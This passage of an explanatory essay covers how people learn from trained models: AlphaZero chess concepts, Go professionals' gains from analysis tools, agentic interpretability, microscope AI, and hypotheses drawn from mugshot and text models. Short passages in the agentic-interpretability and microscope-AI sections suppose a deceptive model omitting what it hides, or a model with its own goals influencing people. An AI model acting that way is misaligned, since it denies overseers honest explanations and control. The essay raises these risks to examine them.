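| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

Together, the players solved 25% of the puzzles before seeing AlphaZero's answers and 47% of the new puzzles afterwards. The journal's table gives the fourth player a gain of 6 points, but the gain calculated from the puzzle counts is about 9.

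One puzzle illustrates what they had to learn. The grandmaster developed a bishop to a sensible central square. AlphaZero first moves the bishop two squares further, which provokes Black into pushing a pawn to chase it away, and then retreats to the square the grandmaster chose. The detour weakens the pawns around Black's king, though it looks like a waste of time. A few moves later, White can give up the queen, the most valuable piece, for a knight and a bishop. This sacrifice leaves White with the better position because Black's pawn has moved, but it would leave White with a lost position if the pawn were still on its old square. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

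Schut and colleagues rightly call the study a proof of concept. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small. The players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two, and whole-number changes that match these counts and the average gain imply a standard error of at least about 0.3. If gains and losses were equally likely, players would improve on at least eight of the ten concepts where scores changed about 5% of the time. The result is encouraging but could still be due to luck.

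The larger problem is that Schut and colleagues describe no control group, so the players may have improved for reasons other than learning the concepts. For example, they may have got used to the format of the puzzles. The second set of puzzles could also well have been easier, because although the researchers assigned puzzles at random, each phase had only four per concept.

Schut and colleagues themselves discuss a third explanation, that the lesson taught the players what sort of answer to expect. The method selects positions where AlphaZero's plans are unlike human play. A player who has just seen a dozen answers that look unnatural can learn to distrust her first natural move. She would then solve more of the new puzzles without having learned any particular concept. The researchers reply that players at this level always look for non-obvious ideas, so they are harder to influence this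 way. That is plausible, but the player who went from none to five could still have been influenced considerably.

A control group could settle this. Other grandmasters would study AlphaZero's moves in equally surprising positions that don't share a concept, then take the same final test. Including puzzles where the natural move is correct would also help, because a player who had only learned to distrust natural moves would do worse on those.

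### What the players saw

The grandmasters saw positions, AlphaZero's moves, and the continuations from its search. They never saw a concept vector, a diagram of the network, or a description of a concept in words. Anyone with access to AlphaZero could have shown them the same material by entering the same positions. The researchers used the network's internals to choose and group those positions.

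Selecting which positions to show could still be valuable, because a program can return moves for more positions than anyone could study in a lifetime, and a grandmaster has time for a few dozen. A good selection makes the common idea easier to see, just as the ingredients of one real recipe helped people recognise a type of dish. Chess coaches already do this when they give students puzzles on one theme.

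However, the study doesn't show that selecting positions using AlphaZero's internals works better than another method. An obvious alternative is to pick positions where AlphaZero's move differs most from grandmasters' moves, which requires only outputs and a database of games. The students trained on random positions don't provide this comparison, because a random position is usually less instructive than a difficult one.

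It is also unclear what the concepts are. Schut and colleagues describe one as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", and warn that any label oversimplifies. They linked the new vectors to known concepts in a graph. The concept behind the bishop puzzle, for instance, had a positive link to gaining space. Such links give players a hint, but they would still have to work out from the examples when the idea applies.

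### Go players before and after they could analyse with a program

Research on Go covers far more players than the chess study and measures their decisions in real matches. In *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, Shin, Kim and Kim (2020) analysed about 1.3 million moves in matches between Korean professionals from January 2014 to March 2020. They compared two periods. In the first, after AlphaGo's victory in March 2016, players could see its moves, but not what it would have done in other positions or how it rated them. The second came after programmers released Leela Zero, a free program of similar design, in October 2017. Tools for studying games with it soon followed.

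For every move, the researchers had Leela Zero estimate how likely the player was to win after the move she made, and after the move the program would have made:

$$\text{gap} = V(\text{after the program's move}) - V(\text{after the player's move})$$

If the program's move gives a 55% chance of winning and the player's gives 52%, the gap is 3 percentage points. The average gap was about 3.5 points. The measure depends on the program's estimates, so players could shrink the gap by copying the program's style. But the gap has some connection with winning, because winners had a smaller average gap than losers (3.43 against 3.88).

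The gap hardly changed in the 19 months after AlphaGo's victory, then narrowed markedly once players had the analysis tools. The improvement came in each player's first 50 moves, with none visible in the middle of the game.

Something else might have improved play at the same time, so the researchers used South Korea's compulsory military service as a natural experiment. Players who were serving when the programs came out had little access to them for at least six months. Relative to this group, the other players' gap fell by 0.076 points between AlphaGo's victory and the release of Leela Zero, which is not statistically significant, and by 0.278 points after the release, which is. Over 50 moves, the later drop saves a player about 14 points of winning probability. Military service before AlphaGo had no significant effect on the gap, so time away from the game probably doesn't explain the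 difference.

Shin, Kim and Kim (2021) conclude in *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, a peer-reviewed version of the study, that players learned from the AI's reasoning processes and not from its actions alone. The difference between the two periods is less certain than this suggests, because the 95% intervals for the two estimates overlap considerably (about −0.34 to 0.18 and −0.46 to −0.09). Players may also have needed more than 19 months to absorb AlphaGo's ideas.

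"Reasoning processes" also overstates what the tools displayed. They showed several candidate moves, the chance of winning after each, and how the game might continue. A player could try her own move and see how much it lowered her chance of winning. Most of this was further output, for positions that the player chose. The tools did not inspect the network's internals or give reasons in words.

Before the tools arrived, players had a limited number of AlphaGo's games, including 50 that it played against itself. With the tools, they could get an answer for any position, including those from their own lost games, and ask what would have happened if they had played elsewhere. Because these changes came at once, the experiment doesn't show which of them helped. It does suggest that people learn more from a model they can question than from a record of its decisions.

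*How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023), a study of 749,190 moves, also found that professionals improved, with the largest gains early in the game, and that their moves matched the program's suggestions more closely. According to *Computers and chess masters*, the improvement in that study was about two percentage points in less than two years, and younger players gained considerably more than older ones.

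### Learning or memorising

Someone who starts to play more like a program may have memorised its moves without understanding them. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) looked for signs of this in more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. The quality of play changed comparatively little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016–17.

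The roughly 60% of moves that didn't match the program's best choice also improved, which memorising the best moves alone can't explain. Players also improved from move 21 to move 50, although by move 21 about 99% of games had reached a sequence that no one in the database had played before. They also responded better when an opponent departed from the program's recommended play, where a memorised sequence would not have helped.

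None of these tests is decisive alone. Analysis tools show several good candidate moves, so a player who had memorised the program's second choice would count as having found her own move. A game that is new as a whole can also contain a familiar pattern in one corner. Together, the tests still make it hard to believe that players only memorised moves.

The players also became more original. In each game, the researchers found the first move that made the sequence new to the database. Before 2016, these novel moves were about 0.61 points worse than other moves, after allowing for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, they were only about 0.09 points worse. Novel moves had improved by about 1.11 points and other moves by about 0.60. Shin and colleagues suggest that the programs encouraged players to explore, and that exploring improved their decisions, but they leave open whether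 one caused the other.

By the tests set out earlier, this is information about the world, here the game of Go. Without the program, the players chose better moves in positions they hadn't seen. Few of the experiments on explanations have measured anything like this. The players were professionals with a strong reason to learn, but they needed years of practice and improved mostly in the opening.

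### Teaching through conversation

The grandmasters saw AlphaZero's answers but couldn't ask about alternatives. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves and see AlphaZero's replies. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) goes further and proposes that a language model teach people about itself in conversation. A method counts as agentic interpretability if the model takes the initiative in explaining, over several turns, and adapts to what the person seems to know. The conversation should leave the person better able to understand the model.

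Their example is a hypothetical version of AlphaZero built on a language model. In conversation, it finds that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow manoeuvres. It then introduces a concept called "super_chess_37", sets puzzles just beyond what she can solve alone, and answers her questions. The value of an explanation depends on what the reader already knows, which a conversation can reveal but the writer of a fixed explanation has to guess.

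The proposal depends on a cooperative model. Kim and colleagues accept that a deceptive model could leave out whatever it was hiding, and recommend inspecting a model's internals directly when the stakes are high. They also suggest combining the two approaches by changing a model's activations while asking it to explain the effect. An explanation that conflicts with the measured effect would be a warning sign.

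Even an honest model's explanation of its own reasoning may be wrong. A language model that plays chess could give fluent reasons for a move that have little to do with how it chose the move. In the earlier experiment with a conversational assistant, people who found its explanations more useful were also more likely to give up their own correct judgements, which is another reason for caution.

Such a method is difficult to test because the person's replies are part of it. Two players will have different conversations, so researchers can't give everyone the same explanation and compare the results. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models as stand-ins for people to some extent, but insist that the final measure is whether people do better at a real task.

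A simple test would avoid some of this difficulty. After the conversation, the researchers would take the model away and show the player new positions, some with the concept and some without. She would have to say which positions contain the concept and what the model would play. If she couldn't, she hasn't learned the concept. The players wouldn't all need to have had the same conversation, but the researchers would need a control group that spent the same time studying with an ordinary chess program. The grandmaster study tested whether players could find the model's moves, but not whether they could tell when a concept was absent, because every puzzle contained one.

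### New words for machine concepts

A concept without a name is hard to discuss, so Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim proposed in 2025 that people and models share new words for such concepts. A language model represents each word in its vocabulary as a list of numbers, so developers can add a word by adding a new list and training its numbers until the word has the intended effect. Kim and colleagues give the example of "machine good", which means what the model treats as a good answer. This may differ from what people mean by "good".

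Once the word exists, a user can put it in an ordinary request. She might ask for an answer that is "machine good", compare it with one that is merely good, and ask the model to describe the difference. The word is more convenient than a concept vector, which requires access to the model's activations.

A word can also give a false sense of understanding. Someone who reads "machine good" will start from what she already means by "good" and may never notice how the two meanings differ. The model's own definition of the word may also be wrong. The test for chess concepts works here too. If a person can predict, for pairs of new answers, which one the model will rate as "machine good", she has learned what the word means.

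### Learning from a model instead of letting it act

If people can learn what a powerful model has learned, perhaps they don't need to let it act. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger calls this proposal microscope AI and credits it to Chris Olah, who studies the internals of neural networks. Developers would train a model to make predictions, examine its internals to find out what it had learned about the world, and use that knowledge themselves. People would keep making the decisions, and a model that never acts has fewer ways to cause harm.

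The chess study is a small example of how this might work, but much work remains. The researchers could run the program as often as they liked and had a clear measure of good play. They still discarded more than 98% of their candidate concepts and couldn't say precisely what the remaining ones were. Microscope AI would need tools that produce knowledge people can state and check, in fields without a reliable measure of success.

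A second objection is that people will be able to use only a fraction of what the model has learned. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, no human player has reached an Elo rating above 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, reached 5,185. Taken at face value, that gap means the best human would win about one game in 1,600. Professionals have learned a good deal from Go programs but still play far worse than the programs do. A company that used its model only to teach people would be at a similar disadvantage against a competitor that let its model make the decisions. Many tasks, such as steering a vehicle, also require fast action more than understanding.

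Keeping a model from acting doesn't make it entirely safe either. People would act on what they learned from its internals, so a model that had come to pursue its own goals could still influence them. The proposal therefore works only if developers can tell a plain predictor from a model with its own goals, which again depends on better tools for examining internals.

There isn't much evidence from outside games. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* describes gameplay as a rare case in which strategies discovered by machines have shaped how people solve problems. Games also make mistakes easy to detect, because a player who learns a bad idea will start losing. Someone who learns a pattern from a model of disease gets no such feedback and must test the pattern on new evidence.

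## Treating learned patterns as hypotheses about the world

When researchers train a supervised model only to explore the data, the labels are what Lipton calls "weak supervision", guiding the model towards patterns related to an outcome. The researchers then examine those patterns for ideas. Lipton's examples are the links between thalidomide and birth defects and between smoking and lung cancer, which even a simple model might reveal. But an unobserved cause could always be producing both of the associated variables, so scientists have to treat the association as a hypothesis and test it.

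A model is most worth examining in this way if it predicts something that existing theories miss. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) describes how economists check for this. In one study of people playing the same game repeatedly, a well-known theory of learning achieved only about 30% of the improvement over a crude guess that a flexible model could achieve. Other researchers looked only at the games where a model predicted people's choices correctly and the theory did not. They needed only the two sets of predictions to find these games, but then had to work out what the games had in common, which is harder when the data are photographs or long texts.

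### What in a face predicts a judge's decision

Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, developed a procedure for photographs. They applied it to judges' decisions about whether to jail defendants before trial, which by law should depend on the defendant's risk. Their data covered 51,751 arrests in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, in which judges jailed about 23% of the defendants.

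One model predicted the judge's decision from records such as the current charge and past convictions. A neural network predicted it from the pixels of the mugshot alone. On the ranking scale used earlier, where guessing scores 0.5, the network scored 0.625, and the two models combined scored 0.780. The photograph alone can therefore account for about 45% of the combined model's advantage over guessing:

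$$\frac{0.625 - 0.5}{0.780 - 0.5} \approx 0.45$$

Measured instead by the share of variation explained, the figure is about 27%. Judges jailed the quarter of defendants with the highest face-based predictions 20.4 percentage points more often than the quarter with the lowest. The gap between people arrested for violent and nonviolent crimes was only 4.8 points. These findings describe how judges decide and don't imply that a face reveals criminal tendencies.

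The network might only have picked up patterns psychologists already knew about. Ludwig and Mullainathan therefore collected each defendant's age, sex, race and skin tone, along with ratings of how attractive, competent, dominant and trustworthy the face looked. They also asked people to guess from pairs of mugshots which defendant a judge had jailed. Together, these measures and guesses explained only 22% of the variation in the network's predictions. Some of the rest could have been error, but controlling for all these factors only slightly weakened the relationship between the predictions and judges' actual decisions.

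To find out what else the network relied on, Ludwig and Mullainathan first considered highlighting pixels. They tried this on a network that predicts age, and the highlights covered almost the whole face. Highlights also don't show how a feature would have to change to alter the prediction. So they trained another network to generate realistic mugshots. They then altered an artificial face step by step to raise or lower the predicted chance of detention, while keeping it realistic. In one pair of images, the predictions were 13% and 41%. As a check, they also altered faces to change the predicted age. People picked the older face 97.8% of the time, and most of their descriptions mentioned age or hair colour.

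Next, 54 people each looked at 50 pairs of faces altered to change their predicted detention risk. They guessed which face had the higher prediction, learned the answer each time, and earned a bonus for being right. They began close to chance and reached 67% accuracy after 30 pairs. Asked to describe the difference, nearly 40% mentioned how well groomed the person was. The researchers didn't name the feature themselves because they might have projected their own ideas onto the pictures.

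A separate group of 343 people then rated the real mugshots for grooming. The researchers trained a new model on pairs of jailed and released defendants with equal grooming scores to look for a second feature, and showed new altered faces to 52 people. About 22% of their comments described a heavier or fuller face.

| | Well-groomed | Heavy-faced |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in detention rate for one standard deviation more of the feature | 2.0 points | 2.8 points |
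| Difference in detention rate between top and bottom quarters | 5.5 points | 7 points |

The 67% accuracy measures what people learned about the model, because the right answer was the model's prediction for an artificial face. The table relates ratings of real faces to what judges did, so it is about the world. It shows sizeable average differences, but together the two features explain only about 0.6% of the variation in judges' decisions, compared with 3.3% for the network's predictions. The two features and all the previously known ones together explain just 27% of the variation in those predictions, so most of what the network picked up is still unnamed.

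The evidence for heavy faces is also stronger than the evidence for grooming. When the researchers put both features and all the other controls into one equation, the effect of grooming shrank by about half and was no longer significant at the 5% level, while the effect of a heavy face barely changed.

Ludwig and Mullainathan also asked whether professionals already knew about these features. Fifteen staff from a public defender's office and a legal aid society judged pairs of mugshots, and their guesses were about as accurate as the network's predictions. The guesses and the predictions each explained about 1.7% of the variation in this smaller set of decisions and together explained 3.4%, so they overlapped little, and the network's information was complementary in the sense used earlier. A few staff mentioned grooming and one mentioned something like a heavy face, but the staff as a group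 named other features more often.

The researchers suspect that judges are making a mistake rather than using the face as a clue to risk, partly because the lawyers were unfamiliar with these features. They also compared the face-based predictions with rearrests among released defendants. If judges cared about the face only as a sign of risk, its link to rearrest would have to be nearly twice as strong as it was. The conclusion is tentative because nobody can observe whether jailed defendants would have been rearrested, and police may react to faces too.

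The researchers did more to check their findings than most. They left 19,009 cases untouched until the journal had accepted the article, and the main results held up on those cases. They also randomly altered mugshots to make defendants look more or less groomed or heavy-faced, and asked volunteers to act as the judge. The volunteers were more likely to detain defendants who looked less groomed or less heavy-faced. This is evidence that appearance affected the volunteers' hypothetical decisions, but Ludwig and Mullainathan say that establishing the cause of real judges' decisions is beyond their article. All the data also come from one county.

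### From a collection of texts to a list of hypotheses

*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) presents HypotheSAEs, a method for analyzing texts. Given a collection of headlines and the number of clicks each received, for example, it lists properties that may predict clicks.

A ready-made language model first turns each text into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers representing its content. Without using the outcome, the researchers train a sparse autoencoder to represent each embedding with a few active features out of about a thousand. They then fit a linear model that predicts the outcome from these features, with a penalty that sets most of the weights to zero. They can adjust the penalty to keep exactly as many features as they want hypotheses, such as 20.

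To describe each remaining feature, the researchers give GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, ten texts on which the feature is strongly active and ten on which it is weakly active, and ask for a property that separates them, such as "mentions being surprised or shocked". They do this three times. A smaller model uses each description to label 200 other texts, and the researchers keep the description whose labels best match the feature.

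A description can fail to predict the outcome even if the feature does, because it may not match the feature well. Let $Z$ be 1 if the feature is active and $\hat{Z}$ be 1 if the text fits the description. Movva and colleagues measure how well each predicts an outcome $Y$ between 0 and 1 by the difference it makes to the average:

$$S(Z) = \big|\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z=1] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z=0]\,\big|$$

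They prove that $S(\hat{Z})$ differs from $S(Z)$ by no more than

$$\delta = \frac{1 - \min\{\text{recall},\ \text{precision}\}}{\min\{\Pr[\hat{Z}=0],\ \Pr[Z=0]\}}$$

Recall is how often the description fits when the feature is active, and precision is how often the feature is active when the description fits.

Suppose a feature is active in 10% of headlines, and 60% of those are popular, compared with 40% of the others. Then $S(Z)$ is 0.20. If recall and precision are both 95%, $\delta$ is $0.05/0.9$, or about 0.06, so the popularity rate must be at least 0.14 higher among headlines that match the description than among those that don't. If they are both 80%, $\delta$ is about 0.22, which is more than $S(Z)$, so the description might not predict popularity at all. The theorem explains why the method can work, but researchers still have to test each description directly.

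Movva and colleagues first tested their method on collections where they knew the answer. They marked Wikipedia articles as positive if they belonged to any of five topics, then checked whether the method could recover those topics. It recovered two exactly. The other three descriptions were related but too narrow or too broad. For example, one description was state highways in New York, when the topic was roads across the Northeast.

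The researchers then used three real datasets: pairs of Upworthy headlines for the same story, Yelp restaurant reviews with star ratings, and speeches by Republicans and Democrats in the US Congress from 2005 to 2007. Each method proposed 20 hypotheses per dataset. A language model labelled held-out texts for each property, and the researchers counted how many properties still predicted the outcome when all 20 were in the same equation.

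| Significant hypotheses out of 20 | Headlines | Reviews | Speeches |
|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| BERTopic (groups texts into topics) | 1 | 12 | 10 |
| NLParam (describes parts of a model trained on the outcome) | 5 | 11 | 8 |
| HypoGeniC (asks a language model for ideas) | 3 | 12 | 5 |

Headlines that mentioned surprise or shock did better, while those that asked the reader a question or mentioned environmental issues did worse. Republicans talked more about illegal immigration, and Democrats criticised tax breaks for the wealthy.

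Prediction is a poor measure of a hypothesis, as the restaurant reviews show. HypoGeniC's 20 hypotheses together predicted ratings slightly better than those from HypotheSAEs, but one of its best, "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience", nearly restates the rating. A restaurant owner could learn something from the HypotheSAEs hypotheses that bad reviews mention food poisoning or dishonest business practices.

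In the speeches, many of the new hypotheses also added to earlier research. Economists had previously listed 300 phrases typical of one party or the other. Of the new method's 100 hypotheses, 33 were significant, and 28 of these still predicted the speaker's party after the researchers accounted for the phrases. The hypotheses can also be easier to interpret than the phrases. "Oil companies" was typical of Democrats, but the phrase alone doesn't show whether they supported or opposed the companies. The corresponding hypothesis was that Democrats criticise them.

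### Testing many hypotheses at once

A method that produces hypotheses easily will also produce false ones. If a researcher tests 20 properties unrelated to the outcome and accepts any result with a 5% chance of arising by luck, the chance of accepting at least one is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%, assuming the tests are independent. To correct for this, Movva and colleagues use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. They accept a hypothesis only if its p-value is below $0.05/20 = 0.0025$, which keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5% for each dataset.

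The researchers choose features using the training texts and test the descriptions on held-out texts, so they need to correct only for the 20 they test. That correction would not be enough if they tested the hypotheses on the same texts that suggested them. Among a thousand meaningless features, about 50 would look significant at the 5% level by chance, and the best 20 would look very convincing. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) recommends pairing a method that generates many hypotheses with statistics designed to test many at once.

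Held-out data can also become a less reliable test when it is reused. A researcher who looks at the held-out results, changes the model and looks again gradually fits her choices to those cases. Ludwig and Mullainathan locked away part of their data for this reason. Correcting for 20 tests also doesn't account for another hundred that someone ran and didn't report.

Another weakness of the text experiments is that a language model labels which headlines "evoke discomfort". If it tends to apply that label to headlines that share some other property, a significant result may reflect that property instead. Human raters could check a sample of the labels.

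### Whether sparse autoencoders are useful

Other results have made researchers doubt sparse autoencoders. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues compared a classifier that read the activations of the language model Gemma-2-9B with one that read a sparse autoencoder's features. They used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. The features gave no advantage, even when training examples were scarce, unbalanced or badly labelled.

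Wu and colleagues (2025) tested 500 concepts and found that four simpler methods, including asking a language model, detected them better than a sparse autoencoder did. Asking also worked better for getting a model to write about a concept. In response to this evidence, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that these results don't count against using sparse autoencoders for discovery. In both sets of tests, the researchers named the concept beforehand. In hypothesis generation, the concept is what they are looking for. Someone who wants to find headlines about dogs can simply ask a language model for them, but she can't ask it to label every headline for a property she hasn't thought of. (The five researchers who make this argument also developed HypotheSAEs.)

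Here, "unknown" means only that researchers didn't know surprise predicts clicks. Surprise itself is a familiar idea, whereas the chess concepts described earlier were supposed to be ideas the players lacked, which are much harder to find and put into words.

The two sets of findings are compatible, because a tool can be a poor detector and still be a good source of hypotheses. A feature for protests that misses half the headlines about protests is unreliable as a detector. But researchers can still take its description, "protests", relabel all the headlines without the autoencoder, and test the hypothesis on the new labels.

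This protects them from accepting false hypotheses, but they can still miss true ones. A feature that doesn't activate on half the relevant headlines will usually have a weaker link to clicks, so the selection step may leave it out, and no later test will reveal the omission. The Wikipedia experiment gives some idea of how often this happens, but only for large, distinct topics. Paulo and Belrose found that the features also vary between training runs, so another run might suggest other hypotheses.

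Peng and colleagues explain the poor detection results by noting that an autoencoder's features contain less information than the activations they reconstruct. Less information doesn't always mean worse detection, because processing can make information easier for a simple classifier to use. In the 113 tasks, however, the autoencoder's processing gave no advantage.

The best evidence that the autoencoder helps discovery comes from removing it. Peng and colleagues report that their hypotheses were worse when they selected numbers directly from the embeddings and described those. Other researchers have used the autoencoder approach to compare language models. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that Grok-4 asks users for more context much more often than GPT-5 does. Users of either model could check this by reading its answers.

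### How far researchers have checked the findings

The headline study is one of the better-tested recent examples of learning about the world by examining a trained network. The 15 significant hypotheses predicted which version of a headline got more clicks in about 4,400 held-out pairs. All 15 remained significant after the researchers accounted for five hypotheses from an earlier study of the same data.

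Upworthy had also shown each visitor one version of the headline at random, so a difference in clicks between two versions must come from the headlines or from luck, not from the kind of people who saw them. But the versions differed in many ways. A headline that mentions shock may also be longer or promise a video, and any of these could have attracted readers. To test surprise itself, researchers would have to write pairs of headlines that differ only in how surprising they are and show them to new readers. Movva and colleagues report no such experiment, and all the headlines come from a single website.

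Experiments are easier when the finding is about a model, because researchers can change the model's activations. Peng and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Lindsey and colleagues examined how a language model writes rhyming couplets. After the model wrote a first line ending in "grab it", a feature for "rabbit" was already active, although the model wouldn't write that word until the end of the next line. This suggested that the model plans its rhyme in advance, and the researchers confirmed it by intervening on the features. This finding is better established than the one about surprise, but it adds to what people know about a language model, not about poetry.

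Researchers have trained sparse autoencoders on models of proteins and identified features that predict how well a protein withstands heat. Peng and colleagues describe the results as hypotheses about how a protein's structure determines its function. Laboratory tests could confirm or refute these hypotheses.

### A true pattern that could harm patients

Even a pattern that holds on new data can lead to a bad decision. In Lipton's pneumonia example, from a 2015 paper by Caruana and other colleagues, patients with asthma died less often because hospitals treated them more aggressively. Some invented numbers show how this can happen.

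| | Deaths with ordinary care | Deaths with intensive care | Share who get intensive care | Deaths overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 20% | 6% | 90% | 7.4% |
| No asthma | 12% | 4% | 10% | 11.2% |

Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous under either kind of care, yet fewer patients with asthma die overall because most of them get intensive care. A model that sees whether a patient has asthma but not which treatment she will get learns the last column. With $t$ for the treatment, its prediction for a patient with asthma is

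$$\Pr(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma}) = \sum_t \Pr(t \mid \text{asthma})\,\Pr(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma}, t)$$

or $0.9 \times 0.06 + 0.1 \times 0.20 = 0.074$. This is a good forecast for as long as hospitals go on treating these patients the same way. An insurer estimating how many patients will die next year should use it.

A doctor choosing who gets intensive care needs to know that patients with asthma face a 20% risk under ordinary care. If she used the model's 7.4% instead, she would withhold intensive care from them first.

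Testing the model on held-out patients wouldn't reveal the problem, because they received the same treatment as the patients in the training data. The model's score wouldn't reveal it either, since a low risk looks equally reassuring whatever it is based on. An explanation that lists asthma among the reasons for the low score gives a doctor a chance to notice the problem. If she knows that hospitals treat patients with asthma aggressively, she can work out that the low risk depends on the care she is about to withhold. She can then disregard the score for this patient and warn the developers.

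The developers could remove asthma from the inputs, but the model might infer it from another input, such as an inhaler prescription. A better solution is to predict the risk under each treatment separately, if the hospital recorded the treatments and the patients who received each one were otherwise comparable.

The explanation helps only because the doctor knows about the treatment. Someone unaware of it could conclude from the same faithful explanation that asthma protects people from pneumonia. If she had seen only the score, she would still have made a bad triage decision, but she wouldn't also have formed a false belief about disease.

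Patterns in texts can reverse in the same way. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) extends the method of Movva and colleagues so that researchers can name circumstances that might matter, such as the policy area or the period, and take them into account when looking for patterns. Researchers still have to think of the relevant circumstance, much as the doctor has to know about the treatment.

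A pattern can also come from the way someone collected the data. *The Criminality From Face Illusion* (2020) criticises a study that claimed to tell criminals from other people by their faces. The photographs of criminals came from a different source than the other photographs, so the network may have learned to recognise scanned prints or a file format. Testing it on more photographs from the same two sources would have confirmed its accuracy without revealing this problem. Ludwig and Mullainathan ran less risk of this because the mugshots of jailed and released defendants came from the same sheriff's office and had the same grey background.

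### When equally accurate models rely on different patterns

A researcher who examines one model may also mistake its solution for the only one. Suppose doctors want to know which of 100 patients have a disease, and the two possible signs are cough and fever. The signs agree in 80 patients and are right in 76 of them. They disagree in the other 20, and each is right for 10. A model that uses only cough gets 86 patients right, and so does a model that uses only fever.

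Someone who examines the cough model will report that cough predicts the disease and may never think about fever, and the reverse is true for the fever model. Each explanation is faithful to its model. The models are equally accurate, so prediction error gives no reason to prefer either, even though their predictions differ for one patient in five.

One remedy is to examine many models. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, a 2019 paper in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, proposes measuring a variable's importance across an entire class of models. In the example, this would show that a model needs only one of the two signs, cough or fever. The researcher could also collect more patients who have only one of the signs, since these cases distinguish the models.

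This problem affects the mugshot study less than it might seem to. A different network with the same accuracy could have produced different altered faces, and viewers might have named other features. But Ludwig and Mullainathan tested whether grooming and heavy faces predicted judges' actual decisions, using ratings from people who had no part in naming those features. The choice of network therefore affects which hypotheses researchers think to test, but not the evidence for a given hypothesis.

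### What turns a pattern into knowledge

The various checks protect against different mistakes, and the asthma pattern would pass most of them.

| Check | Mistake it can reveal | Result for the asthma pattern |
|---|---|---|
| New cases from the same source | The pattern arose by chance | Passes |
| Other accurate models | The pattern is one of several that predict equally well | Probably passes |
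| Cases from other places or periods | The pattern comes from local practice or the way someone collected the data | Passes wherever hospitals treat asthma patients in the same way |
| An experiment that changes the supposed cause | Something else causes the outcome | Fails if read as a claim that asthma protects people |

How many checks a pattern needs depends on how people will use it. Forecasting next year's deaths only requires the pattern to continue. A doctor who uses it to choose a treatment relies on a claim about what the treatment does, and predictive accuracy on past patients, however high, can't establish that claim.

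Researchers can't randomly assign people to have asthma, and withholding intensive care from patients who need it would be unethical. Doctors would have to rely on records of who received which treatment and on what they already know about the disease. Headlines are much easier to test, because an editor can write two versions and have the answer within days. A model that suggests many ideas is useful when experiments are this easy, even if most of the ideas are wrong. But researchers can test only a few ideas when experiments are slow or impossible, so they need a reason besides the model's accuracy to choose which ones.
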